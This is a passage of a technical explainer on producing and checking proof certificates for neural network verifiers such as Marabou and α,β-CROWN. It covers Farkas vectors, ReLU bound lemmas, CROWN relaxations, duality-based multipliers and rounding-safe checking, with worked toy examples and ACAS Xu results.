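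A working group called SONNX (Safe ONNX) formed in 2024 to define a subset of ONNX for safety-critical systems, but Roy and colleagues report that it has announced no release date. *Dependable AI*, by Critical Software, a company in the group, describes two papers accepted for 2026 conferences, one on operators and one on whole graphs. According to the company, they include a formally verified reference implementation that developers can use to test faster code. The code published with the operators paper, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, covers only some of the operators.

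The missing semantics matter much less for ACAS Xu than for a large image network, because matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU leave little room for disagreement. The exception is how addition combines arrays of different shapes, which Cordeiro and colleagues list among the details that ONNX leaves to outside software. For a network with convolutions, whoever writes the checker's file reader has to choose an interpretation of each operator and should publish that choice with the certificate.

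## Certifying linear contradictions and case splits

The verifier has to show that no values satisfy the given constraints. In 2022, Isac and colleagues extended Marabou to record evidence of this as it searches. The certificate is a tree of case splits with a list of multipliers at each leaf. The lists come from a version of the Farkas lemma, a classical result about systems of linear inequalities.

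### Refuting linear constraints with one vector

The linear constraints at a leaf have the form A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u, where V is the list of n variables, A is the tableau with one row for each of the m equations, and l and u are the lists of lower and upper bounds. An extra variable can replace a constant in an equation. For example, 2x + z = 3 becomes 2x + z + s = 0, with both bounds on s set to −3.

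Isac and colleagues prove that exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some V satisfies both A·V = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u.
- There is a list w of m numbers such that wᵀAV < 0 for every V with l ≤ V ≤ u.

The list w, called a Farkas vector, contains one multiplier per equation. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives a single equation, c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ = 0, which every solution must satisfy. If the left-hand side is negative for all values within the bounds, the equations have no solution within those bounds.

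A checker relies on only one direction of the lemma, namely that a Farkas vector rules out a solution. To prove this, suppose w is a Farkas vector and V is a solution. Since A·V = 0, wᵀAV is also 0. But V lies within the bounds, so wᵀAV is negative. This is a contradiction, so V can't exist.

The checker doesn't have to try every V to confirm that w is a Farkas vector. Within the bounds, each variable can take any value regardless of the others. The sum is therefore largest when every variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound and every variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound:

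largest value = Σ (over cᵢ > 0) cᵢ·uᵢ + Σ (over cᵢ < 0) cᵢ·lᵢ

If this number is negative, the checker accepts the leaf. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) includes this sum in its statement of the lemma, so the checker tests the condition exactly as the lemma states it. Computing the coefficients takes at most m × n multiplications, and the sum takes n more.

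The verifier relies on the other direction of the lemma, which guarantees that a Farkas vector exists whenever the constraints have no solution. As V ranges over all values within the bounds, A·V traces out a closed convex region. If that region doesn't contain 0, a plane separates it from 0, and a vector perpendicular to the plane serves as w. An error in this part of the theory might leave the verifier without a certificate, but it couldn't make the checker accept a false one.

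Other work on certificates uses the more common form of the lemma, in which the multipliers apply to inequalities. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) has a small example with the constraints z₁ ≤ 1/4, z₂ ≤ 1/4 and −z₁ − z₂ ≤ −7/12. Adding the three gives 0 ≤ −1/12, which is false, so the multipliers (1, 1, 1) are a certificate. In this form the variables must cancel exactly, and the multipliers can't be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

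In Marabou's version, the multipliers apply to equations and can have either sign. The certificate doesn't need multipliers for the bounds, since the signs of the coefficients determine which bounds to use. In the format with auxiliary variables, an ACAS Xu network has 605 equations and 910 variables before preprocessing, so a Farkas vector has 605 entries. A list that also covered the lower and upper bounds would have 2,425.

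### The toy network, leaf by leaf

The toy network from the first section has three equations, which give three rows:

- Row 1: x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0
- Row 2: −b₂ − 2f₁ = 0
- Row 3: f₂ − y = 0

The query's bounds are 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 and 0.25 ≤ y ≤ 0.5. These linear constraints have a solution if the verifier ignores the ReLUs, so no Farkas vector exists for the whole query, and the verifier has to split. Isac and colleagues split on the first neuron and then, in its active case, on the second, which produces three leaves.

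**If the first neuron is inactive**, the split adds b₁ ≤ 0 and f₁ = 0. The vector (−1, 0, 0) multiplies row 1 by −1 and the other rows by 0, which gives −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0. The left-hand side is largest when x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and b₁ = 0, where it equals −2 + 1 + 0 = −1. It can't reach 0, so the leaf has no solution.

When the **first neuron is active and the second is inactive**, the split on the second neuron adds f₂ = 0, but the query requires f₂ ≥ 0.25 because f₂ equals y. Marabou has already recorded 0.25 as a lower bound on f₂, so the two bounds on f₂ conflict, and the certificate only has to name that variable. If the recorded bounds covered only y, a vector would prove the contradiction instead. Row 3 alone gives f₂ − y, which is at most 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

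**Both neurons active.** Each active case adds an equation to the tableau and a lower bound on the neuron's input:

- Row 4: b₁ − f₁ = 0, with b₁ ≥ 0
- Row 5: b₂ − f₂ = 0, with b₂ ≥ 0

The vector is (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0). Adding −2 times row 1, 1 times row 2, and −2 times row 4 cancels b₁ and f₁ and leaves −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0. The left-hand side is at most −2·2 + 2·1 − 0 = −2, so this leaf has no solution either.

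A different vector can fail even though the leaf is contradictory. In the leaf with the first neuron inactive, the vector (1, 0, 0) gives x₁ − x₂ − b₁. This expression can be positive, so the vector doesn't prove a contradiction and the checker would reject it.

However, the vector doesn't have to be exact. Suppose rounding changes the vector for the leaf with both neurons active to (−2, 1, 0, −1.999, 0). The terms in b₁ and f₁ no longer cancel, and the sum becomes −2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.001b₁ − b₂ − 0.001f₁. Since b₁ is at most 4 and f₁ is at least 0, the sum's largest value is −1.996, which is still negative. A checker with exact arithmetic can therefore accept a vector that the verifier computed with rounding errors. The common form of the lemma requires exact cancellation, so an error like this would invalidate the certificate.

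Wide bounds reduce this tolerance. If the only known upper bound on b₁ were 4,000, the leftover term 0.001b₁ could be as large as 4, so the largest value of the sum would be +2. The checker would reject the vector even though the leaf still has no solution.

The choice of splits also affects how many leaves the certificate needs. The newer format with auxiliary variables includes the row f₁ − b₁ − a₁ = 0 from the start, with a₁ ≥ 0. If the second neuron is active, row 2 plus 2 times this row minus 2 times row 1 gives −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ − 2a₁, which is at most −2. Neither this calculation nor the contradiction between f₂ = 0 and y ≥ 0.25 depends on the phase of the first neuron, so a verifier that split only on the second neuron would need two leaves.

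### How Marabou obtains the vectors

Marabou gets its Farkas vectors from the Simplex algorithm with little extra work. Simplex multiplies equations by constants and adds them together, so every equation it derives is a combination of the original rows. It reports UNSAT in two cases: a variable's lower bound is above its upper bound, or a derived equation shows that some variable can't meet its bounds. In the leaf with both neurons active, for example, Simplex derives b₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂. Since x₁ is at least 2 and x₂ is at most 1, b₂ is at most −2 and can't reach the required 0.

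The solver can read the multipliers for a derived equation off the equation itself. Each row has its own extra variable, like the s that absorbed a constant earlier, which initially has coefficient 1 in that row and appears in no other row. Its coefficient in a derived equation is therefore that row's multiplier. For example, if the extra variable for row 2 has coefficient 5 in a derived equation, then that equation contains 5 times row 2.

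Bound tightening makes this harder. Verifiers repeatedly use equations to derive tighter bounds on variables, then use those bounds to derive others. One run can include many thousands of these steps. Storing a separate proof for each would take a lot of memory, and many of the steps would be irrelevant to the final contradiction.

Isac and colleagues avoid this by storing only two vectors for each variable x, written here as up(x) and low(x). These vectors record how the current upper and lower bounds on x follow from the ground bounds, which are those in the query and those added by case splits. All the vectors start as zeros because a ground bound needs no justification.

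Suppose Marabou lowers the upper bound of x using an equation e of the form x = c₁x₁ + … + cₖxₖ. The new bound combines the upper bounds of the variables with positive coefficients and the lower bounds of those with negative coefficients. The update rule for the vector has the same form:

up(x) := Σ (over cⱼ > 0) cⱼ·up(xⱼ) + Σ (over cⱼ < 0) cⱼ·low(xⱼ) + coef(e)

Here coef(e) is the list of multipliers that produces c₁x₁ + … + cₖxₖ − x = 0 from the original rows. The rule for lower bounds is the same with up and low swapped.

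In the leaf with both neurons active, three updates produce the certificate:

1. Row 1 gives b₁ ≥ 2 − 1 = 1, so low(b₁) becomes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).
2. Row 4 gives f₁ ≥ 1, so low(f₁) becomes low(b₁) + (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0).
3. Row 2 gives b₂ ≤ −2, so up(b₂) becomes −2·low(f₁) + (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) = (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0).

The split requires b₂ ≥ 0. This is a ground bound, so low(b₂) is a list of zeros. The two bounds on b₂ contradict each other, and up(b₂) − low(b₂) is the Farkas vector from before.

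For any vector v, let R(v) = vᵀAV, the combination of rows that v produces. The vector up(x) is correct if x + R(up(x)) never exceeds the current upper bound of x whenever all variables are within their ground bounds. After an update, x + R(up(x)) equals the sum of the terms cⱼ·(xⱼ + R(vⱼ)), where vⱼ is the vector that the rule used for xⱼ. If the older vectors were correct, each term is at most cⱼ times the bound used for xⱼ, so the sum is at most the new upper bound of x. Every update therefore preserves correctness, even if it builds on a long series of earlier tightenings.

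When the lower bound of x exceeds its upper bound, up(x) − low(x) is a Farkas vector. Subtracting x + R(low(x)) from x + R(up(x)) leaves R(up(x) − low(x)), which is at most the upper bound minus the lower bound and is therefore negative.

For a network encoded with n variables and m equations, the solver stores 2n vectors of m entries each, so it needs O(n·m) memory regardless of how many bounds it tightens. For an ACAS Xu network with 910 variables and 605 equations, this is about 1.1 million numbers, or about 9 megabytes at 64 bits each. A leaf of the certificate needs only one such vector.

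At each case split, the new bounds become ground bounds and Marabou resets their vectors to zero. It can keep all the other vectors because a split only tightens the ground bounds. Suppose a vector proves z ≤ 3 from x₁ ≤ 4 and x₂ ≥ 1, using z = x₁ − x₂. If a split lowers the upper bound on x₁ to 2, the same vector proves z ≤ 1. When the search returns to an earlier state, Marabou restores that state's ground bounds and vectors.

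### Bounds that follow from the ReLU

Farkas vectors combine linear equations, so they can't justify a bound that depends on the kink in a ReLU. Isac and colleagues handle such bounds with a fixed list of rules. For a neuron with input b and output f, their rules are:

| Known bound | New bound | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| f ≥ p, where p > 0 | b ≥ p | If the output is positive, it equals the input |
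| b ≥ p, where p > 0 | f ≥ p | A positive input passes through unchanged |
| f ≤ q | b ≤ q | The input is never larger than the output |
| b ≤ q, where q ≤ 0 | f ≤ 0 | The neuron is inactive |
| b ≤ q, where q > 0 | f ≤ q | The output is either 0 or the input |

When Marabou uses one of these rules, it adds a bound lemma to the current node of the certificate. The lemma contains the new bound, the rule, and a vector that proves the known bound. The new bound then counts as a ground bound in that node and all its descendants, so later vectors can use it without proving it again.

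With bound lemmas, the toy query needs no case splits. Using the vector (1, 0, 0), row 1 gives b₁ ≥ 1, and the second rule in the table turns this into the lemma f₁ ≥ 1. Using the vector (0, 1, 0), row 2 then gives b₂ ≤ −2, so the second neuron is inactive and the fourth rule gives the lemma f₂ ≤ 0. The vector (0, 0, 1) then selects row 3, where f₂ − y is at most 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The certificate is a single node with two lemmas and one Farkas vector, and it records the same reasoning that bound propagation used to settle this query in the first section.

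In the newer format, two of the rules in the table don't need a lemma. The tableau contains f − b − a = 0 with a ≥ 0, so f ≥ b is a linear fact. Vectors can therefore justify deriving f ≥ p from b ≥ p and b ≤ q from f ≤ q. The other three rules still depend on the ReLU.

Each lemma enlarges the certificate because its vector is as long as a leaf's vector. Marabou records lemmas as it finds them, before it is clear whether the final proof will use them. Many are unnecessary, and removing them shrinks the certificate considerably.

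The same approach works for other functions made of linear pieces, provided the developers supply rules for each function and the tree has a branch for each piece. The 2025 follow-up by Isac and colleagues includes a network with max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid have no linear pieces, so splitting them never makes a leaf's constraints exactly linear.

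### What the checker does at each node

The checker starts at the root of the tree and works down each branch in turn, keeping a list of the equations and bounds that apply at its current position.

1. At the root, it confirms that the constraints match the query.
2. At a case split, it confirms that the branches correspond to the phases of a ReLU in the query. Before it enters a branch, it adds that branch's bounds, and in the 2022 format the equation f = b for an active neuron.
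3. At a bound lemma, it uses the vector to recompute the known bound, confirms that the rule is on the permitted list, and applies the new bound.
4. At a leaf, it confirms that two bounds conflict, or computes the combination of rows and confirms that its largest value is negative.

If every step succeeds, the query is UNSAT. The splits cover every possible combination of phases, and no combination has a solution.

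Marabou can also split on the value of one variable, which Desmartin and colleagues describe as x ≤ c in one branch and x ≥ c in the other. The checker has to confirm that both branches use the same c. If a faulty verifier produced the branches x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2, it could refute both and still miss a violation at x = 1.5.

The arithmetic in these steps uses only multiplication, addition and comparison, with no division. Isac and colleagues argue that this makes the checker numerically more stable than the verifier, and they propose that users simply trust the checker.

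The checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so rounding could make a sum look slightly negative when it isn't. The code also isn't guaranteed to be correct. Desmartin and colleagues raise both concerns and wrote their own checker in response.

The C++ checker is also part of Marabou. According to Wu and colleagues, Marabou runs it automatically after an UNSAT verdict in certificate mode. This is convenient, but the checker may share code with the rest of Marabou, such as the code that stores the query, so a bug there could affect both. A separate program that reads the certificate from a file would be more independent.

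### The test on ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 queries, four properties for each of 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 of them. The certificates for those 113 contained about 1.46 million leaves in total, or roughly 13,000 per query on average.

The checker rejected 77 leaves, or about one in 19,000. These were spread over 16 queries, and a single rejected leaf invalidates a certificate, so the checker accepted the complete certificate for 97 of the 113 queries (86%). Most of the other 16 had only a few rejected leaves, but one had many. Isac and colleagues suspect that this query is numerically difficult in itself, for example because its equations contain very small coefficients.

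To check the verdicts, they gave the 77 leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver. SMT solvers decide whether logical formulas that include arithmetic have a solution, and they usually avoid rounding errors. If cvc5 had found a solution to any leaf, Marabou's UNSAT verdict on that query would have been wrong. But cvc5 found that all 77 were UNSAT, in less than 20 seconds each.

A contradiction existed at every rejected leaf, but the multipliers Marabou had recorded failed to prove it. Rounding is the likely cause, because Marabou updates its vectors in floating point at each step and errors can build up over a long run. Isac and colleagues report in their conference slides that all of Marabou's answers on this benchmark were correct. That conclusion depends on cvc5 for the rejected leaves, the floating-point checker for the others, and Marabou's uncertified preprocessor for the whole query.

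The experiment turned up no wrong UNSAT verdicts, so it couldn't show whether the checker would catch one. The lemma is the reason to expect that it would.

The test also suggests a practical way to repair certificates. A user can let a fast verifier build the tree and call an exact solver only at the leaves the checker rejects. SMT solvers are very slow at verifying whole networks, but the search had already solved most of the problem before reaching these leaves. Isac and colleagues propose using an SMT solver that produces its own proofs, so that its proof of a leaf can replace the faulty vector in the tree. Without such a proof, the user has to trust the SMT solver, at least for the repaired leaves.

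### What the low overhead leaves out

Producing certificates increased Marabou's running time by only 5.7% on average. Isac and colleagues report that checking was faster than solving by "a factor of 66.5% on average", which could mean that checking took either one third or two thirds of the solving time.

The 5.7% slowdown comes only from recording the proof. For the test, the researchers turned off every bound propagation component that they hadn't adapted to produce certificates. They had adapted Simplex and some of the interval-based tightening that uses one equation at a time. A user who normally runs Marabou with all its features would therefore lose more speed. According to Wu and colleagues, certificate mode still supported only some of Marabou's features by 2024 and couldn't run the search in parallel.

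Memory is a bigger obstacle than time. When Isac and colleagues repeated the ACAS Xu test for their 2025 paper, they gave each query 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours. The existing version of certificate mode solved 123 of the 180 queries, 82 of them UNSAT. The other 57 ran out of memory, and none reached the time limit. One query still either failed its check or ran out of memory, depending on the version they ran, and they again suspect numerical instability.

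The missing bound propagation is harder to restore than the other features because it relies on relaxations. A certificate would have to prove that each relaxation contains its ReLU, and the rules for bound lemmas don't cover such proofs. In 2025, Isac and colleagues still listed this as future work.

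## Certifying bounds obtained by relaxation and bound propagation

A relaxation replaces a ReLU with linear inequalities, so a certificate that uses a relaxation has to show that the inequalities hold for every value the neuron can take. For a single neuron, the checker can confirm this with two comparisons. It can then repeat the verifier's bound calculation from a list of slopes and multipliers. Any slopes and multipliers within the permitted ranges give a valid bound, though perhaps a weak one, so it doesn't matter how the verifier found them.

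The fastest verifiers calculate their bounds in ordinary floating point. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN bounds a function from below with a linear function and computes that linear function's minimum over a box of inputs. During branch and bound, the verifier processes tens of thousands of such boxes at once on a graphics processor. Ladner and colleagues list 32-bit and 64-bit floating point as α,β-CROWN's options. At either precision, a rounding error can make a slightly negative minimum come out positive.

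### The relaxation of one neuron

Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, and its output is f = ReLU(z). If l is at least 0, then f = z, and if u is at most 0, then f = 0. Only a neuron with l < 0 < u needs a relaxation, which consists of three inequalities:

- f ≥ 0
- f ≥ z
- f ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On this interval, the graph of the ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The third inequality comes from the line through the two endpoints. Together, the inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Verifiers based on mixed-integer programming get the same triangle when they let the 0-or-1 variable for the neuron's phase take any value in between, as *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proves.

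CROWN, the bound propagation method on which α,β-CROWN builds, uses only one line on each side of the ReLU. The upper line is the third inequality, and the lower line is f ≥ αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. The lower line follows from adding α times f ≥ z to (1 − α) times f ≥ 0.

To check an upper line f ≤ sz + t, the checker evaluates it at the two ends and confirms that s·l + t ≥ 0 and s·u + t ≥ u. The ReLU is convex, so a line that is on or above it at both ends is on or above it everywhere between them. Any line that passes this check is therefore valid, even if it isn't the exact one. For l = −1 and u = 2, the exact line is (2/3)z + 2/3. Rounding it up to 0.67z + 0.67 gives a valid line, with values 0 and 2.01 at the ends, but rounding it down to 0.66z + 0.66 gives 1.98 at z = 2, where the value must be at least 2.

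### The backward pass

CROWN starts from the output and works back to the inputs. To find a lower bound on an output y, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant, it takes these steps:

1. Replace each f that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each f that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. Both replacements can only make the expression smaller.
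2. The expression now contains the neurons' inputs z. Replace each z with the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs that defines it.
3. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, which gives y ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + e.
4. Compute the minimum over the input box by setting xⱼ to its lower limit if aⱼ is positive and to its upper limit if aⱼ is negative.

For an upper bound, the lines and limits swap roles.

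The example network of Desmartin and colleagues shows why this beats intervals. Its neurons have inputs z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁, its output is y = 2f₂ − f₁, and both x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. Since z₁ is never negative, f₁ = z₁. Since z₂ lies between −1 and 1, f₂ ≤ (z₂ + 1)/2. The backward pass gives

y ≤ (z₂ + 1) − z₁ = (x₂ − x₁ + 1) − (2x₁ + x₂) = 1 − 3x₁ ≤ 1.

Interval propagation gave only y ≤ 2 for this network, but the true maximum is 1, at the input (0, 1). The backward pass gives y ≤ 1 because the x₂ terms from the two neurons cancel. Interval propagation misses this cancellation because it bounds each neuron separately.

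### A certificate with two neurons

An even smaller network shows what happens when the numbers in a certificate are slightly wrong. It takes one input x between −1 and 1 and computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|, so the true range of y is 0 to 1.

Suppose the property is that y stays below 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so intervals give y ≤ 2, which is inconclusive. The upper line for each neuron is (z + 1)/2, so

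y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1,

which proves the property.

For a lower bound, the certificate supplies a slope for each neuron, and the checker derives y ≥ α₁x − α₂x = (α₁ − α₂)x. Slopes of 0.5 and 0.5 give y ≥ 0, the best possible bound. If rounding changes the second slope to 0.49, the checker derives y ≥ 0.01x and therefore y ≥ −0.01, which is weaker but still true. Slopes of 1 and 0 are a poor choice, but they also give a true bound, y ≥ −1.

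Errors in the upper line are more dangerous. Suppose the certificate contains the line 0.5z + 0.49 for both neurons. At z = 1 the line gives 0.99, but the ReLU gives 1. At z = −1 it gives −0.01, but the ReLU gives 0. The line is below the ReLU at both ends, so the checker must reject it. A checker that accepted it would conclude that y ≤ 0.98, although y is 1 when x is 1. The simplest way to avoid this problem is to leave upper lines out of the certificate and let the checker compute them from l and u.

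### Multipliers for case splits

A case split adds a constraint such as z ≥ 0 for a neuron in its active branch. If the neuron's input depends directly on one network input, the verifier can shrink the input box. For a neuron deeper in the network, the constraint usually doesn't correspond to a box, so the last step of the backward pass would not use it. Wang and colleagues solved this problem in *Beta-CROWN* with a second set of free numbers, written β.

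In the active branch, z ≥ 0, so subtracting βz from a lower bound keeps the bound valid for any β ≥ 0. In the inactive branch, z ≤ 0, so the verifier adds βz instead. The backward pass then carries the βz term to the inputs, where it can cancel an unfavorable coefficient.

On the branch x ≥ 0 of the two-neuron network, the first neuron is active, so its slope is exactly 1. If the second neuron has slope 0, the backward pass gives y ≥ x, which has a minimum of −1 over the original box. Subtracting βx from the right-hand side gives y ≥ (1 − β)x, so β = 1 raises the bound from −1 to 0. The bounds for other values of β are also valid, such as −0.1 for β = 0.9 and −1 for β = 2.

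A negative β is not allowed, because it can produce a false bound. To bound y from above in the same branch, the verifier computes a lower bound on −y. The first neuron's output is x and the second's is at most (−x + 1)/2, so −y ≥ −x/2 − 1/2. With β = −0.5, the terms in x would cancel and leave −y ≥ −1/2. Then y could never exceed 0.5, which is false at x = 1. The checker therefore has to confirm that no β is negative.

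### Why the search need not be trusted

The general reason is a fact from optimization theory called weak duality. Suppose all the linear constraints, including the relaxations, have the form Av ≤ b, where v lists the variables. The claim is that some weighted sum g·v is at most t. The certificate is a list λ of multipliers, one per constraint, that satisfies three conditions:

- λ ≥ 0
- λᵀA = gᵀ
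- λᵀb ≤ t

For any v that satisfies the constraints, g·v = λᵀAv ≤ λᵀb ≤ t. The equality uses the second condition, and the first inequality holds because multiplying an inequality by a non-negative number preserves it. The proof doesn't depend on how λ was found. By strong duality, some λ gives the exact maximum of the relaxed problem if that maximum is finite, but only the verifier needs this result.

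The backward pass builds such a list. The slope α divides a neuron's multiplier between f ≥ z and f ≥ 0. Each β is the multiplier of a split constraint, and the remaining input coefficients become multipliers of the box limits. The second condition holds automatically because each substitution eliminates one set of variables. If the resulting bound contradicts the query, these multipliers and one for the violated property form a Farkas vector.

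According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN optimizes its bounds by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the free numbers in whichever direction improves the result. An accepted bound is still true if the optimizer stops early or contains a bug. The checker only has to confirm that each α is between 0 and 1 and each β is at least 0, then repeat the backward pass once.

Weak duality doesn't promise that good multipliers exist. Troxell and colleagues build convolutional networks from pairs of neurons that share an input but add different constants to it. A simple version is f₁ = ReLU(s) and f₂ = ReLU(s − 0.2), with s between −1 and 1. The difference f₁ − f₂ is never negative. But the relaxation allows f₂ to be as large as 0.4(s + 1), so the backward pass gives

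f₁ − f₂ ≥ (α − 0.4)s − 0.4.

The best slope is 0.4, which gives a lower bound of −0.4, so no certificate of this kind can prove that the difference is at least 0. A case split on the first neuron can prove it if the verifier also updates the bounds on the second. If s ≥ 0, the second neuron's input lies between −0.2 and 0.8, its upper line becomes 0.8s, and the difference is at least 0.2s. If s ≤ 0, both outputs are 0.

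### Intermediate bounds need proofs too

The upper line for a neuron depends on l and u, so a certificate must also justify those bounds. The false bound z₂ ≤ 0.4 from the earlier example with Desmartin and colleagues' network would make a relaxation unsound too. The upper line becomes (2/7)(z₂ + 1), and the backward pass gives y ≤ 4/7, although the network reaches y = 1.

The checker can prevent this by working through the network one layer at a time, using only ranges it has already established. The inputs of the first hidden layer are weighted sums of the network's inputs, so their ranges follow from the box. These ranges determine the lines for the first layer, which the checker uses to bound the second layer's inputs. Those bounds determine the next set of lines, and so on to the output.

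This adds a lot of data, because each intermediate bound comes from its own backward pass and can have its own slopes. An ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 neurons. If every neuron needed a relaxation, the 100 lower and upper bounds for the second layer would use up to 50 slopes each, those for the third layer up to 100 each, and so on. All the layers together would use up to 75,000 slopes, before any case splits.

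A producer can reduce this by using the same slopes for many bounds, which weakens some of them. It can also leave the checker to compute plain intervals for neurons where a tighter range makes no difference, since a range that is too wide is always safe. Finally, it can prove the bounds once for the whole input region and reuse them in every branch, because each branch covers only part of that region. Tighter bounds that hold only in one branch need a separate proof there.

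Some verifiers tighten these bounds during the search. With exact linear optimization, a vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters would need 152,000 optimizations for a single subproblem, according to slides for the α,β-CROWN Team's *Clip and Verify*. The team calls this completely intractable for standard solvers. *Clip and Verify* instead reuses linear constraints on the inputs that the search has already produced, and tightens each bound with a one-variable dual problem.

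This shortcut would also suit a certificate. Suppose the verifier wants a lower bound on a·x + c and already knows that g·x + h ≤ 0 throughout the subproblem. For any μ ≥ 0,

a·x + c ≥ (a + μg)·x + c + μh,

and the checker can compute the minimum of the right-hand side over the box. The certificate would need only the number μ for each tightened bound, plus a proof of the constraint that it uses.

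Cutting planes don't fit this scheme as easily. These are extra inequalities, often involving several neurons, that exclude part of the relaxation but no real behavior of the network. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN uses them to tighten its bounds. Because a useful cutting plane doesn't follow from the relaxed constraints, multipliers for those constraints can't prove it. It needs its own proof, for example by cases. They also report that α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, and slopes and multipliers alone wouldn't cover those results either. Until someone finds a way to certify these steps, a user who needs a certificate would have to run the verifier without them.

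### What to store and what to recompute

The smallest certificate stores only α, β and the splits, and the checker derives everything else. But the checker then has to implement the backward pass for every type of layer, including convolutions, which enlarges the trusted base.

A certificate can instead store all the multipliers λ. The checker then needs only a general routine for linear inequalities, with no code specific to neural networks. However, a separate check must confirm that the inequalities correctly describe the network and its relaxations. The stored multipliers must also make the variables cancel exactly, whereas a backward pass ensures this by construction.

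*CROWNNodeCertAlphaBeta*, from LeanDojo, the project that publishes TorchLean, documents a certificate format that stores more data than necessary. For each operation in the network, the file can contain a range for every value, linear lower and upper bounds, the slopes α, and a list called "beta". The checker recomputes the linear bounds and accepts the certificate if they match the stored ones up to a small tolerance.

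Each entry in "beta" is −1, 0 or 1, marking a neuron as inactive, undecided or active, and is not a multiplier. In the branch x ≥ 0 of the two-neuron network, the list could mark the first neuron as active. But the format has no field for the multiplier that raises the bound from −1 to 0, so the producer would have to shrink the input range or choose a better slope for the second neuron.

Accepting approximate matches is also risky, because a stored bound even slightly stronger than the one the checker derives is unproven. If the checker derives y ≥ −0.01, it can safely accept a stored lower bound of −0.02 but not one of −0.0099999, even though the second is closer. A checker should therefore accept a stored bound only if it is no stronger than its own, or ignore the stored bound and use its own.

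### Exact fractions or safe rounding

Exact fractions remove rounding errors from the check, but their numerators and denominators can become very long. The weights contribute little to this because their denominators are powers of two, but the slope u/(u − l) of an upper line can have any denominator. Adding fifty terms with unrelated denominators can produce a fraction whose denominator is the product of all fifty. The checker can avoid this by rounding each upper line upwards to a nearby line with power-of-two denominators and checking that the new line is still an upper bound at l and u.

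Instead of exact arithmetic, the checker can use floating-point arithmetic and round every result in the safe direction. For a lower bound, it rounds constants down. It can also round down the coefficient of any f, because f is never negative. If a variable can have either sign, the checker subtracts the largest possible rounding error times the variable's largest absolute value. This is much faster, but it weakens the bounds slightly at each layer, and the user has to trust that the processor and the compiled program round as instructed.

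Neither method can certify a verdict that depended on a rounding error. Suppose the verifier computes a lower bound of 0.0000003, but the same multipliers give −0.0000002 in exact arithmetic. The checker will derive a valid negative bound, which doesn't prove that the output is positive. The property may still be true, so the verifier should try again with better multipliers or another split. It can avoid most of these failures by continuing until its bound exceeds zero by a margin, such as 0.0001.

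### Repairing multipliers that almost work

An optimizer may return a slope of 1.0000001 or a β of −0.000000001, which are slightly outside their permitted ranges. Replacing them with 1 and 0 and recomputing the bound fixes this. No other values need adjusting, because each slope and each β has its own range.

A full list of multipliers takes more work, because λᵀA must equal gᵀ exactly. Gokavarapu has an example with two neurons, f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 3/4) and f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 3/4), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The upper lines simplify to f₁ ≤ x₁/4 and f₂ ≤ x₂/4. To prove that f₁ + f₂ ≤ 1/2, the certificate combines four inequalities:

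- x₁ ≤ 1, with multiplier 1/4
- x₂ ≤ 1, with multiplier 1/4
- f₁ − x₁/4 ≤ 0, with multiplier 1
- f₂ − x₂/4 ≤ 0, with multiplier 1

If a floating-point solver returns 0.2499 and 0.2501 for the first two multipliers, the terms in x₁ and x₂ no longer cancel, so an exact checker rejects the list. But the combined inequality, f₁ + f₂ − 0.0001x₁ + 0.0001x₂ ≤ 0.5, can be rearranged as f₁ + f₂ ≤ 0.5 + 0.0001x₁ − 0.0001x₂. Since x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least 0, the sum f₁ + f₂ is at most 0.5001. This repaired bound is slightly weaker, but it is valid and needs no new optimization.

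As with Marabou's Farkas vectors, narrow limits on the variables keep the loss small. If the loss is too large, the producer can keep the solver's choice of which multipliers are nonzero and solve the cancellation equations again in fractions. In the example, the equations give 1/4 for both faulty multipliers. Solving again takes longer, and it fails if the solver chose the wrong constraints, because the equations may then have no solution or require a negative multiplier.

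### Sigmoid, softmax and attention

The values of the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), are usually irrational, so a certificate can't store the exact line through two points on the curve. Between z = 0 and z = 2, the curve bends downwards, so the line through its endpoints is a valid lower bound. The slope of that line is 0.190398…, which rounds to 0.1904. But the rounded line, 0.5 + 0.1904z, reaches 0.8808 at z = 2, where the sigmoid is about 0.880797. The line is about three millionths too high there, so the checker has to reject it. Rounding the slope down to 0.1903 instead keeps the line from rising above the curve.

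If the range includes both negative and positive inputs, the sigmoid is convex on one part and concave on the other, so checking the ends is no longer enough. The gap between a line and the curve can also be smallest where their slopes are equal. The sigmoid's slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so setting this equal to the line's slope gives at most two more points to check. The verifier may need a numerical search to find a good line, but the checker evaluates the sigmoid at no more than four points.

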